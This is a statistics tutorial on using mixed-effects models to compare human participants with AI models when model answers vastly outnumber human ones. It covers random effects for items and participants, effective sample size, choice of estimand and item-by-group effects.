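# Comparing people and AI models with mixed-effects models when the samples are very unequal

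## The problem of unequal samples and the parts of a mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model is a regression for data in which the same people or test questions appear repeatedly. Psychologists and linguists adopted these models after *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) showed how to apply them to experiments in which many participants respond to the same words. Researchers who compare people with AI models have similar data, but their samples are very unequal. They have a few dozen people and one AI model that can answer every question as many times as they like. They want to know whether the AI model does better than people, by how much, and how sure they can be.

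### Why one side is so much larger

Human samples are limited because people must be paid and get tired. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of the cognitive abilities of language models, paid 36 people $70 each for a session of up to five hours and advised them to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid $14 an hour for human answers to questions about images. Of the 153 people who started, 33 did not finish within 140 minutes and had to be rejected. Each person answered only 240 of the 960 items, so each item received four to nine answers in each of four viewing conditions.

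Model answers have none of these problems. A worked example in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) uses illustrative prices of $8 per participant and $0.002 per model answer, so one participant costs as much as 4,000 model answers. The difference is smaller but still large in a real case. The auction experiments in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) cost under $400 in model calls, compared with roughly $15,000 for a comparable human study. Researchers therefore rarely have a reason to stop at equal numbers. For example, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares 172 people with more than 560 simulated participants for each model.

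### The example

In this invented example, a test has 100 items. Fifty people each answer 20 of them, so every item gets 10 human answers. One model, with one prompt, answers every item 100 times.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | 50 participants, 20 items each | 1 model, 100 runs on each item |
| Answers per item | 10 | 100 |
| Answers in all | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct | 70% | 80% |

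A sparse variant keeps the model's 10,000 answers but has only 50 human answers in total, so at least half of the items have no human answer. Real studies seldom have so few human answers, though some come close. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) had a target of at least three per scenario.

The model leads by 10 percentage points, but this estimate is subject to sampling error. The standard error is how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if someone repeated the study with new samples. For a share *p* of *n* independent answers, it is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which gives 1.4 points for the people and 0.4 for the model. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.5 points.

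This formula is too simple, for reasons explained below, but it shows that imbalance is not in itself an error. Deleting 9,000 model answers to make the groups equal would make the comparison slightly less precise, raising the standard error of the difference from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

Mixed-effects models do not need equal numbers of observations. The textbook chapter *Linear mixed models* lists this as an advantage over repeated-measures analysis of variance, the older standard method. Baayen and colleagues simulated experiments with no true effect and deleted a random 20% of the data. The false-positive rate was 5.2%, close to the 5% target. This is only modest support, because the simulation tested missing data, not a tenfold difference in size between two groups.

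A large total number of answers can make a comparison look more precise than it is. The sparse variant has 10,050 answers, but the standard error of the difference between people and models is about 6.5 points, nearly all of it because there are only 50 human answers.

### Items, participants and runs

An item is one question, stimulus or task that participants and models answer. A participant is one human being who answers some or all of the items. A run is one answer by a model to one item in a fresh context, with no memory of earlier answers. The group is the side of the comparison an answer comes from, human or model. (A run looks like the model's counterpart to a participant, but 100 runs of one model are not 100 people.)

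Two factors are crossed when units of one are paired with several units of the other. In the example, participants and items are crossed, since each participant answers 20 items and each item is answered by 10 participants. The crossing is only partial, because nobody sees all 100 items. A factor is nested in another when each of its units belongs to just one unit of the other, as pupils belong to one school. Runs are nested in items because each run belongs to a single item, and participants are nested in groups because each participant belongs to a single group. The distinction matters because many treatments of these models deal mainly with nested data, as Baayen and colleagues complained, whereas people answering a shared set of items produce crossed data.

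### The simplest equation

The word "mixed" means that one equation contains both fixed and random effects, in the definition of *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), which documents a widely used software package. For a comparison of people with a model, the simplest such equation is:

answer = overall level + group difference + item intercept + participant intercept + noise

or in symbols:

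*y* = β₀ + β₁ · group + *u*(item) + *v*(participant) + *e*

Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let "group" be 0 for people and 1 for the model. The overall level β₀ is then 0.70, the chance that an average participant gets an average item right. The group difference β₁ is 0.10 and applies only to the model's answers.

Suppose item 37 is hard, with an item intercept of −0.15, so every person or model is 15 percentage points less likely to get it right. Participant 12 is fairly good, with a participant intercept of +0.05, so her chance on item 37 is 0.70 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60. If she gets it wrong, *y* is 0 and the noise is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. The AI model's chance on the same item is 0.70 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.65, with no participant intercept because no participant took part. If it gets the item right, *y* is 1 and the noise is 1 − 0.65 = +0.35.

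Baayen and colleagues split up the reaction times in a small invented data set in the same way. One participant responds to one word in 466 milliseconds. That is the general level of 522.2, minus 28.3 because the word is easy, 26.2 because the participant is fast, and 2.0 for noise.

β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects, quantities that the analyst wants for their own sake. The intercepts *u* and *v* are random effects: each is the deviation of one sampled unit, and the analyst treats it as a draw from a distribution. They are random intercepts in particular, because each moves all answers to one item, or all answers by one participant, up or down by the same amount. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the difference by imagining a repeat of the experiment. A second study would estimate the same β₁, but it would have other participants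 with other intercepts. Item 37 and participant 12 are of interest mainly as samples of what items and participants are like.

For that reason, the fitting procedure first estimates how widely the 150 intercepts vary, rather than estimating each one separately. These estimated variances are called variance components. The procedure then estimates the intercept for each item and participant as a compromise between that unit's own answers and the distribution of all units, which is called partial pooling.

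Suppose item intercepts have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and participant intercepts have a standard deviation of 10, so their variances are 0.0225 and 0.0100. A single human answer with a 70% chance of being right has a total variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, which leaves 0.1775, or about 85%, for noise. But noise averages out fastest, because the human data contain 1,000 draws of noise and only 50 draws of a participant.

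### What a t-test or an average leaves out

Answers from the same participant are correlated. If participant 12 does better than expected on one item, she will probably do so on the next. A t-test on all 11,000 answers ignores this correlation. It uses the simple standard error from above, 1.5 points, which assumes that the answers are independent once we know which group they came from.

The variance components give the correct standard error for the difference between the groups. Each of the 100 items makes up the same share of both groups' responses, so the item intercepts cancel in the difference, but the participant intercepts do not. The participant intercepts add 0.0100/50 to the variance of the difference, the human noise adds 0.1775/1,000, and the model's noise adds very little. The square root of the sum is a standard error of 2.0 points. A lead of 10 points is still clear with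 that standard error. A lead of 3.5 points would look solid with a standard error of 1.5 points but doubtful with 2.0.

The simplest equation assumes that the human-model gap is the same for every item. If the gap varies between items, even 2.0 is too low. Barr and colleagues warn against models with only random intercepts, because this variation can be mistaken for an overall effect.

The mistake can be much larger for a single group. The simple formula gives the model's 80% a standard error of 0.4 points. If the 100 items are a sample from a larger pool of possible items, their differences in difficulty also count, and the standard error rises to 1.5 points. More runs on the same 100 items hardly change it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a gap of similar size in real data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 1.34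 points after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 without. The clustering in DROP comes from related questions, but Miller rejects pooling repeated answers to one question for the same reason.

Barr and colleagues give the example of a pet-food maker that compares two recipes over 28 days. A t-test on the 56 meals gives *p* = 0.09, but only seven cats took part, so the meals carry less evidence about cats in general than 56 independent observations would. Repeated meals do let the analyst separate a cat's appetite from the effect of the recipe, which a single meal per cat would not allow.

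Another common shortcut is to reduce each participant to one percentage, giving perhaps 50 human scores, and test those averages. This avoids treating one person's answers as independent, but it also discards the record of which items each person saw, so someone who happened to get 20 hard items looks weak. Baayen and colleagues simulated experiments with 20 participants, 40 items and no true effect. Tests on participant averages gave false positives 24% of the time at a nominal 5% level, compared with 5.5% for a mixed-effects model. The two conditions used different words, so a chance surplus of easy words in one condition looked like an effect. A human-model comparison on shared items is less prone to this mistake, unless people and the model answer the items in different proportions.

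Averaging by item instead hides how much less precise the human percentages are. Each item has a human percentage from 10 answers and a model percentage from 100, with standard errors of very roughly 14 and 4 points. The item average also mixes the difficulty of the item with the ability of the ten people who happened to be given it. The method breaks down in the sparse variant, where at least 50 items have no human average and any item with a single human answer scores either 0% or 100%.

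A mixed-effects model takes the single answers as they are. Each one keeps its item and, where there is one, its participant.

### Right-or-wrong answers and the logit link

So far the equation has added percentage points, which is easy to read but can give impossible values, such as 105% for a good participant on an easy item. Intervals around average percentages can also exceed 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging* gives the example of a mean of 90% with an interval from 65% to 115%.

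The usual remedy is to do the adding on another scale. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)). It is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so any sum of effects turns back into a probability between 0 and 1. The function that connects the two scales is the logit link:

logit of the chance of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ · group + *u*(item) + *v*(participant)

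The model no longer has a separate noise term. The randomness now comes from whether an answer with, say, a 60% probability of being right turns out right or wrong.

In the example, 70% is 0.85 on the logit scale and 80% is 1.39. The group difference is 0.54, so the AI model's odds of a right answer are about 1.7 times the human odds. A fitted model would put both levels somewhat further from zero, because they would describe an average participant on an average item, not the average over all participants and items. An item intercept of +1 raises a 70% chance to 86% and an 80% chance to 92%. The shift is the same on the logit scale but smaller in percentage points closer to 100%. If the participant also has an intercept of +1, the 70% becomes 95%. Adding percentage points instead could have given a total above 100%.

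Without the group term, this is the Rasch model from educational testing, apart from notation. In that model, the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability minus an item's difficulty. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) makes the same connection for AI coding agents, with agent runs as the persons and programming tasks as the items. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) includes the group term to compare people and language models on a grammar test, with random intercepts for participants and items.

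Random intercepts may change the estimated effects very little. Kang and colleagues analysed their human answers with an ordinary logistic regression and again with random intercepts for participants and items, and the effects of the viewing conditions agreed to within 0.1 percentage points. Their design was close to balanced, with every item in every condition. If the harder items had been mostly in one condition, the two analyses could have given different estimates.

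## Deciding what is compared and counting the independent units

The AI model in the example leads people by 10 percentage points. That could mean that this model does better than people on these 100 items, that it does better on all items of the same kind, or that AI models in general do better than people. The quantity a study sets out to estimate is its estimand. Analysts should choose it before they fit a regression, because the same 11,000 answers are strong evidence for some of these claims and almost none for others.

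### Four claims from the same answers

| Claim | What the study must sample | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| This model beats these 50 people on these 100 items | Only answers | 11,000 answers |
| This model beats people in general on these 100 items | Participants | 50 participants |
| This model beats people in general on items of this kind | Participants and items | 50 participants, 100 items |
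| AI models in general beat people in general on items of this kind | Models, participants and items | 1 model, 50 participants, 100 items |

Each row makes a wider claim than the one above it and needs a further kind of independent unit, meaning something that the study sampled separately and that the claim generalises over. Participants become a sample once the claim covers people who did not take the test. Items become a sample once it covers questions that are not on the test. ("People in general" still means the population that the participants came from. Fifty students at one university are a sample of students there.)

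The example's data cannot support the last claim. More runs would not help, because a thousand runs of one model still count as only one model. Similarly, tossing one coin a thousand times gives a precise estimate of its bias but no information about how much bias varies between coins.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three units. The unit of observation is a single response. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researchers sampled or manipulated independently. It is the model when comparing several models, the prompt when studying prompt wordings, and the session when testing how stable one model's answers are. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researchers draw their conclusion. Analysing single responses as if each came from an independent participant is pseudoreplication, which makes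 standard errors too small.

Lin suggests including at least about 20 models before estimating how much models vary, if the claims are about models in general. With fewer than five, the results describe only the models in the study. These numbers come from research on clustered human data, and Lin warns that no single cutoff works for every design. Many models also share training data, so 20 models may amount to fewer than 20 independent units.

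### What 10,000 model answers are worth

Answers to the same item are correlated, just as answers from the same participant are, so a second run on item 37 adds less information than a run on a new item. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which Kish proposed in 1965 for samples that come in clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that classify texts:

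effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of answers per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If clusters differ in size, their average size is a reasonable substitute for *m*. The denominator is the design effect, which is the variance of the average divided by the variance it would have if all *n* answers were independent. The effective *n* equals *n* when ρ = 0 and falls to the number of clusters when ρ = 1, because all answers in a cluster are then identical.

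In the example, the AI model's answers have a total variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. If its chance of a right answer varies from item to item with a variance of 0.07, then ρ is 0.07/0.16 = 0.4375. Each cluster consists of the 100 runs on one item, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.4375 = 44.3. The 10,000 answers therefore estimate the model's accuracy only as precisely as 10,000/44.3, or about 226, independent answers would, each to a different item. The standard error of the model's 80% is √(0.16/226) = 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.4 from the simple formula.

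(The simplest equation gave items a variance of only 0.0225, which led to a standard error of 1.5 points. That variance covers only the difficulty that an item has for people and the model alike. The other 0.0475 comes from items that are unusually easy or hard for this model in particular, assuming the two parts are unrelated.)

Extra runs soon add little information. One run per item gives 100 independent answers, ten runs give the equivalent of 203, and a hundred runs give the equivalent of 226. More runs can't raise this above 229, which is the number of items divided by ρ.

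Real data can lose even more information to correlation. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. On one benchmark, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten judgments of an item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, found a lower correlation of 0.258, but its 2,400 answers, 20 to each of 120 prompts, still carried only as much information as 407 independent ones.

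A data set's effective *n* depends on what the analyst wants to know. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 rows that were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and about 621 at the 95th percentile. The effective *n* varies much more in our example. If the claim is only about these 100 items, the only sampling error is the variation between runs on the same item, which has a variance of 0.16 − 0.07 = 0.09. The standard error falls to √(0.09/10,000) = 0.3 points. For this narrow claim, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to nearly 18,000 answers to randomly chosen items, because every item had exactly 100 runs and the choice of items adds no error.

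The design effect of 44 does not apply to the difference between people and the model either, because the part of an item's difficulty that they share cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparisons between models that answered the same prompts. Shared prompts make those comparisons more precise, so dividing by the design effect would correct in the wrong direction. One solution is to analyze differences from the start. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, pairs the results of two conditions on each task and defines ρ as the share of the variance of those paired differences that lies between tasks.

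The part that does not cancel is the 0.0475 from items that suit the AI model unusually well or badly. These are item-by-group effects: on such items the human-model gap departs from its average. Whether they add to the standard error of the 10-point lead depends on the claim:

- For this model against these 50 people on these 100 items, only noise counts, and the standard error is 1.4 points.
- For people in general on these 100 items, the participant intercepts count too, which gives 2.0 points, as before.
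- For people in general on items of this kind, the item-by-group effects add 0.0475/100 to the variance, and the standard error is 2.9 points.

The lead holds under all three claims, although its 95% interval widens from about 6–14 points under the second to about 4–16 under the third. We can't compute a standard error for models in general, because we can't estimate how much models differ from only one model.

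### These items or items of this kind

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two claims about items in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. In the document's example, an AI model's estimated accuracy is 80% on both measures, but the 95% interval is about 79.4% to 80.6% for benchmark accuracy and about 75% to 85% for generalized accuracy.

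Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on the benchmark, but the benchmark has too few questions to show that that model would also do better on another test of the same kind.

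A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. An interval is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which accuracy it describes. Mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, but they require more assumptions about the data.

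NIST leaves the choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy to the evaluator. Most people who quote a benchmark score want to know about performance beyond the benchmark's own questions, which favours generalized accuracy. But test writers rarely draw questions at random from a defined pool. They write questions until they have enough, so nobody has listed the wider population of similar questions. The larger standard error for generalized accuracy still reflects the uncertainty better than the smaller one, but it accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, not for bias in the choice of topics. Benchmark accuracy is sufficient when no wider pool exists, as with a test on the capitals of all 50 US states.

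Psychological testing has the same problem. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), which covers 889 sets of test responses, treats items as fixed. It says that its reliability figures may be too optimistic for readers interested in the trait rather than the particular questionnaire. If items are treated as a sample, differences in how well particular items suit particular people count as error, which can lower reliability but never raise it. The paper also cites Ahmed and colleagues' reanalyses of randomized trials, in which the added uncertainty was large enough to change conclusions.

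Comparisons of people with AI models are probably at least as vulnerable to this, because items that are hard for one group may not be hard for the other. On one science benchmark, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard a question was for the 22 models and how hard its writer had rated it.

### This model or models in general

Researchers face the same choice about models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial for applied linguists, addresses it with generalizability theory, which splits the variance of scores by source and estimates how well the scores would generalize to other, equally acceptable conditions. In the tutorial's simulated data, three language models score 120 short requests written by learners of English, with four wordings of the scoring instructions and five runs of each combination, for 7,200 scores in all.

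The five runs of one model with one prompt agree very well, with a median reliability of .93, but they all share whatever is peculiar to that model and wording. Once Kishore counts differences between models and prompts as error, the reliability of a single score is only .74. Making five runs instead of one raises it to .78. Making one run with each of three models raises it to .87 and costs less.

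The reliability coefficient here is the variance between requests divided by the sum of that variance and the error. For scores averaged over four prompts and three models, the variance between requests is 1.089 and the error is 0.079, so the coefficient is 1.089/1.168 = .93. Of the error, 0.051 comes from differences in how the models rank the requests. This counts as error if the researcher wants to generalize to other capable models. If the three models are the measuring instrument and the researcher doesn't want to draw conclusions about others, the models are fixed and their average judgment is the quantity being measured. The 0.051 then moves from the error to the signal, and the coefficient becomes 1.140/1.168 = .98.

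Both calculations use the same scores. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about this panel of models' judgments, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

Treating models as a random sample is difficult when there are only a few. In the tutorial, the estimated variance in how severely the models score is 0.077, but the 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136, because three models provide very little information about how much models vary. Kishore advises researchers to report such intervals, to consider Bayesian estimation, or to treat the models as fixed and restrict their claims. Researchers who compare people with a single AI model have only the last option.

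### Runs, seeds and personas as participants

Many studies call repeated runs "participants", and there is a reasonable argument for counting runs as independent. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that answers from fresh contexts may be "conditionally independent". Given the same model, prompt and settings, each answer is a new draw from the same distribution, unaffected by earlier answers. Runs are cleaner than human data in this respect, since a participant who answers 20 items in a row may learn or get tired. A mixed-effects model also assumes that noise is conditionally independent, so the analyst can keep all 10,000 answers as long as the item effects account for the clustering.

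The argument against counting runs as people is that all runs of a model share the same parameters and training, whereas different people have different histories. If the model has learned something false that leads it to fail an item, most of a thousand runs will fail that item. Averaging over runs therefore leaves the model's mistakes in place, although averaging over many people can remove individual mistakes. Lin cites experiments by Aher and colleagues in which simulated people failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of an average of many guesses to be more accurate than most of the guesses. That effect depends on independent errors, which the simulated people did not have.

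These two arguments are compatible because fresh runs are independent evidence about what one model does with one item, but not about how a population of models or people varies. Model answers also tend to vary less than human ones, so Lin warns that a researcher who uses model data to plan a human study will recruit far too few people.

The problem is harder to notice when the groups have similar sizes. For one game, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* compares 67 people with about 50 simulated participants per model, using *t*-tests for independent samples. Each player made 150 choices against a computer opponent. The paper reduces each game to an average payoff, which is sensible because the choices within a game depend on each other. The tests can legitimately be used to compare people with a particular model given this prompt, and GPT-5 earned about as much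 as people did, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.12). But the GPT-5 sample consists of repeated games by one model, so it does not contain 50 independent players, even though it is similar in size to the human sample.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) define their "LLM-participants" more explicitly, as separate series of calls to a model, each with its own seed, a number that controls the random choices in the experiment. An earlier data set had 60 per model and the main one had 30 per model and condition, with no human participants in either. The seed determines which gambles the model sees and in what order, so two models with the same seed get the same materials, which makes a seed more like a version of a test than a person.

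In one condition, the models rated how it would feel to win or lose various sums, with a separate prompt for every rating. The 80 ratings of one LLM-participant therefore share only a label. In another condition, the earlier ratings stayed in the prompt, and the series developed quite different patterns. Treating each series as a unit makes sense in that condition, although a series is not equivalent to a person.

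Most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. For Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted difference was 24.3, with a 95% interval from 23.6 to 24.9. Across the nine models in the main data set, the difference ranged from −1.3 to 24.3, a span about 20 times the width of that interval. Thirty LLM-participants were therefore plenty to describe one model, but they could not have shown how another model would respond. Marks and Vollberg also report that the effect appeared in 210 of 270 LLM-participants, but for a claim about language models in general, the more relevant count is eight of the nine models.

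An older study, *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the choice of unit can change a result. The researchers gave 12 language experiments to ChatGPT and a smaller model, Vicuna, presented each item 1,000 times, and analysed the answers with mixed-effects models. In one experiment, the models had to decide whether each of 20 invented words referred to a round or a spiky shape. Vicuna answered "round" 38% of the time for round-sounding words and 32% of the time for spiky-sounding ones. If the 20,000 answers were independent, this difference would be about nine standard errors from zero. The mixed-effects analysis put it at 2.3, which is much closer to what 20 words can support. ChatGPT's rates were 79% and 49%, and the same change of method reduces the difference from more than 40 standard errors to 5.9.

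Repeated answers can still cause problems in a mixed-effects model. Cai and colleagues gave Vicuna one item per run but gave ChatGPT many items in one session, where earlier answers could affect later ones. For data like these, Lin recommends a random intercept for each session as well as each item. One ChatGPT comparison, from an experiment with 54 trivia questions, has a reported standard error of 0.00 and a *z* value of 122,035. Fifty-four questions cannot justify that much certainty, so the fitting procedure probably failed.

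Other studies give each run a persona, a short description of the person the model should answer as. Personas can make the answers more varied, but the variation comes from descriptions that the researchers chose and one model interpreted. A thousand personas are therefore a sample of descriptions, and a claim about the people described needs data from those people. Lin asks that the model's answers match people's answers in their spread and correlations as well as their averages.

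## Writing the model with random effects for items and participants

A claim that generalises over participants and items needs a regression with random effects for both. Psychologists accepted this early for participants but took decades to accept it for items.

### Clark's argument about items

*The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, published by the psychologist Herbert Clark in 1973, criticised how psychologists analysed experiments on language. They treated the participants as a sample from a larger population, but not the words. Suppose 50 people recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. Testing 5,000 people would measure very precisely how much faster people recognise these nouns than these verbs, but a few unusually familiar nouns could still explain the whole difference. As Barr and colleagues summarise the argument, words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, so repeated answers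 to the same word are not independent.

Clark proposed a test statistic, min-*F*′, that allowed for both kinds of variation. Many researchers thought it too conservative, so they instead ran two analyses of variance, one on participant averages and one on item averages, and accepted results that were significant in both. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) showed by simulation that either analysis alone could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Requiring significance in both is safer, but according to Barr and colleagues it still gives too many false positives when an effect varies across both people and items.

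Baayen and colleagues put crossed random effects for participants and items into one equation, so a single standard error reflects both samples. This removed the need for separate analyses by participant and by item.

### How many random effects to include

A random slope is a random effect that lets the size of an effect differ between participants or items, which a random intercept can't do. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with invented reaction times. People respond 40 milliseconds faster on average to one type of word than to another, but for one participant the difference is 134 milliseconds. A random intercept can't account for the extra 94 milliseconds, because it shifts her responses to both types equally.

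Psychologists disagree about how many random slopes to include. For testing a hypothesis chosen in advance, Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random slope the design allows. In their simulations, leaving out slopes that existed could raise the false positive rate to levels they call catastrophic, while including slopes that did not exist reduced power only slightly. Choosing slopes by looking at the data typically gave a negligible gain in power over the maximal model.

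Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, reply that most experiments are too small for the maximal model. If an experiment has *k* conditions, and every participant and every item appears in all of them, the model has *k*(*k* + 1)/2 variances and covariances for participants and as many again for items. One experiment that Barr and colleagues had analysed had eight conditions, which meant estimating 72 variances and covariances from only 56 participants and 32 items. The fit took 39,004 iterations and produced plausible estimates, but a principal components analysis then showed that the data supported only four of the eight possible dimensions of variation for participants and five of the eight for items.

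Bates and colleagues cut the model's 16 variance components to three with no significant loss of fit, and the conclusions about the experimental effects stayed the same. One of the three remaining components was a random slope for items.

*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) also favours the smaller model, which had the best chance of detecting a true effect in its simulations. It adds that in a balanced design the random effects change only the standard errors, not the estimated effects. That result does not carry over to data with large imbalances.

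Researchers still disagree about which random slopes to include. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand foreign accents, calls the maximal and data-driven approaches the two predominant philosophies and says that only the random intercepts are uncontroversial. A good compromise is to start with the maximal model and decide in advance what to drop if the software can't fit it. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, planned to remove slopes for interactions first and intercepts last.

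The dispute matters much less for comparing people with one AI model. Each participant belongs to only one group, so the group difference can't vary within a participant. It can vary between items, since both groups answer each one. With two groups, *k* is 2 and the maximal model has to estimate only three quantities for items, which 100 items can support.

The main risk is dropping the slope because a significance test did not detect it. In the sparse variant, a test on 50 human answers could easily miss large variation between items. Bates and colleagues themselves point out that a non-significant variance may still be greater than zero.

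### Two item effects instead of one

The simplest equation gives an average participant a 55% chance of answering item 37 correctly and the AI model a 65% chance, the same 10-point gap as on every other item. Its shared item intercept assumes that each item is harder or easier than average by the same amount for both groups. If that is wrong, the intercepts will mostly reflect how hard the items are for the AI model, which gave ten times as many answers as the participants.

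The solution is to give each item two effects, one for people and one for the AI model. Suppose people average 70% correct and the AI model averages 80%, and item 37 has an effect of −0.15 for people and +0.05 for the AI model. People then get this item right 55% of the time, and the AI model gets it right 85% of the time. The gap is 30 points on this item and 10 points on average, so the item-by-group effect is +20 points, which equals the difference between the item's two effects.

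The two effects of an item may be related, so the fitting procedure estimates three quantities: the standard deviation of the human item effects (σ_H), the standard deviation of the model item effects (σ_M) and the correlation between them (*r*). The variance of the item-by-group effects follows from these:

variance = σ_H² + σ_M² − 2*r*σ_Hσ_M

In the example, the human item effects have a variance of 0.0225 and the model item effects a variance of 0.07. The earlier item-by-group variance of 0.0475 corresponds to a correlation of 0.57. Keeping the two spreads fixed and changing only the correlation gives:

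| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of item-by-group effects | Standard error of the 10-point lead, for items of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.57 | 22 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.3 | 26 points | 3.3 points |
| 0 | 30 points | 3.6 points |

The item-by-group effects remain even when *r* is 1, because difficulty varies more from item to item for the AI model than for people.

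### Do people and models find the same items hard?

Published measurements of the agreement are well below 1. *HUME* (2025), which tests people on tasks normally used to evaluate text-embedding models, reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and language-model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57 for individual models. These figures are for whole tasks, and agreement on single items within a task could be higher or lower.

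*RIDE* (2025) compares individual mathematics problems. Human difficulty ratings from AoPS, a mathematics education site, had a correlation of −0.52 with the average accuracy of language models. Harder problems should have lower accuracy, so this is again moderate agreement. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found less agreement when it compared difficulty estimated from language models' answers with several human-based measures. The correlations were positive but weak on ARC, a set of science questions, and most were near zero or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of many subjects.

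NIST's evaluation of 22 models found only a weak relationship between how hard questions were for the models and how hard the question writers had labelled them. The median difficulty for the models was nearly the same for questions labelled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and expert-level. Such results are hard to interpret because people and models may find different questions hard, but the labels may also be wrong about what people find hard. Inaccurate labels could also explain part of the weak agreement in *RIDE*, because an expert's rating doesn't measure how many people solved a problem.

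*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that grade short answers, found no reliable relationship between how well human graders agreed with each other on an item and how well the models agreed with people. Graders can disagree because the marking guide is vague, so their disagreement is a different kind of difficulty from getting a question wrong.

Two groups can also agree about the order of the items and still differ in other ways. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to estimate the difficulty of exam questions by having language models play the examinees. In one case the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the items ranged from −2 to 2. The paper also cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which ten language models consistently underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-item Brazilian national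 test. Simulated examinees tend to be too able and too similar to one another. A regression with two item effects separates these problems. The group difference β₁ reflects a difference in level, σ_H and σ_M reflect a difference in spread, and *r* reflects a difference in order.

Analysts can estimate *r* from their own data, but correlating the raw percentages tends to give too low a value. In the example, each human percentage comes from ten answers, and only about 55% of the variance in these percentages reflects real differences between items. The correlation between the human and model percentages would therefore be about 0.42, although the true value is 0.57. A mixed-effects model estimates the noise separately, so it can estimate the true correlation directly.

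### Differential item functioning

Educational testers have studied item-by-group effects for decades under the name differential item functioning. In the definition given by Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, an item has this property if two equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of getting it right:

P(correct | ability, group 1) ≠ P(correct | ability, group 0)

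Differential item functioning is uniform if the item favours the same group at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the favoured group changes with ability. The usual test, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds of a right answer within each band. Another method regresses the answer on ability, group, and the interaction between ability and group.

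An item-by-group effect is uniform differential item functioning treated as random. *Random Item Slope Regression* (Donnellan, Usami and Murayama, 2023) notes that testers normally treat these effects as fixed, estimating one for each item without assuming how they are distributed. A mixed-effects model also estimates their spread, which claims about items outside the test depend on.

The standard tests do not work well with a single AI model. Its 100 runs all have the same ability, so sorting them by total score only sorts them by luck. The data also can't show whether an item suits AI models in general or only this one. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a model that has memorised one question. This would be a peculiarity of one test-taker if there were many models on each side, but with only one AI model it can't be distinguished from an effect of the whole group.

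Testers also use the result differently, to find affected items and revise or remove them. The Stanford chapter describes mathematics questions written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, which some models may handle better for reasons unrelated to mathematical reasoning. Removing such questions can be sensible if the formatting is irrelevant to the claim. But removing every item with an unusual human-model gap would leave items whose gaps vary less than is typical for that kind of item, so the standard error would be too small.

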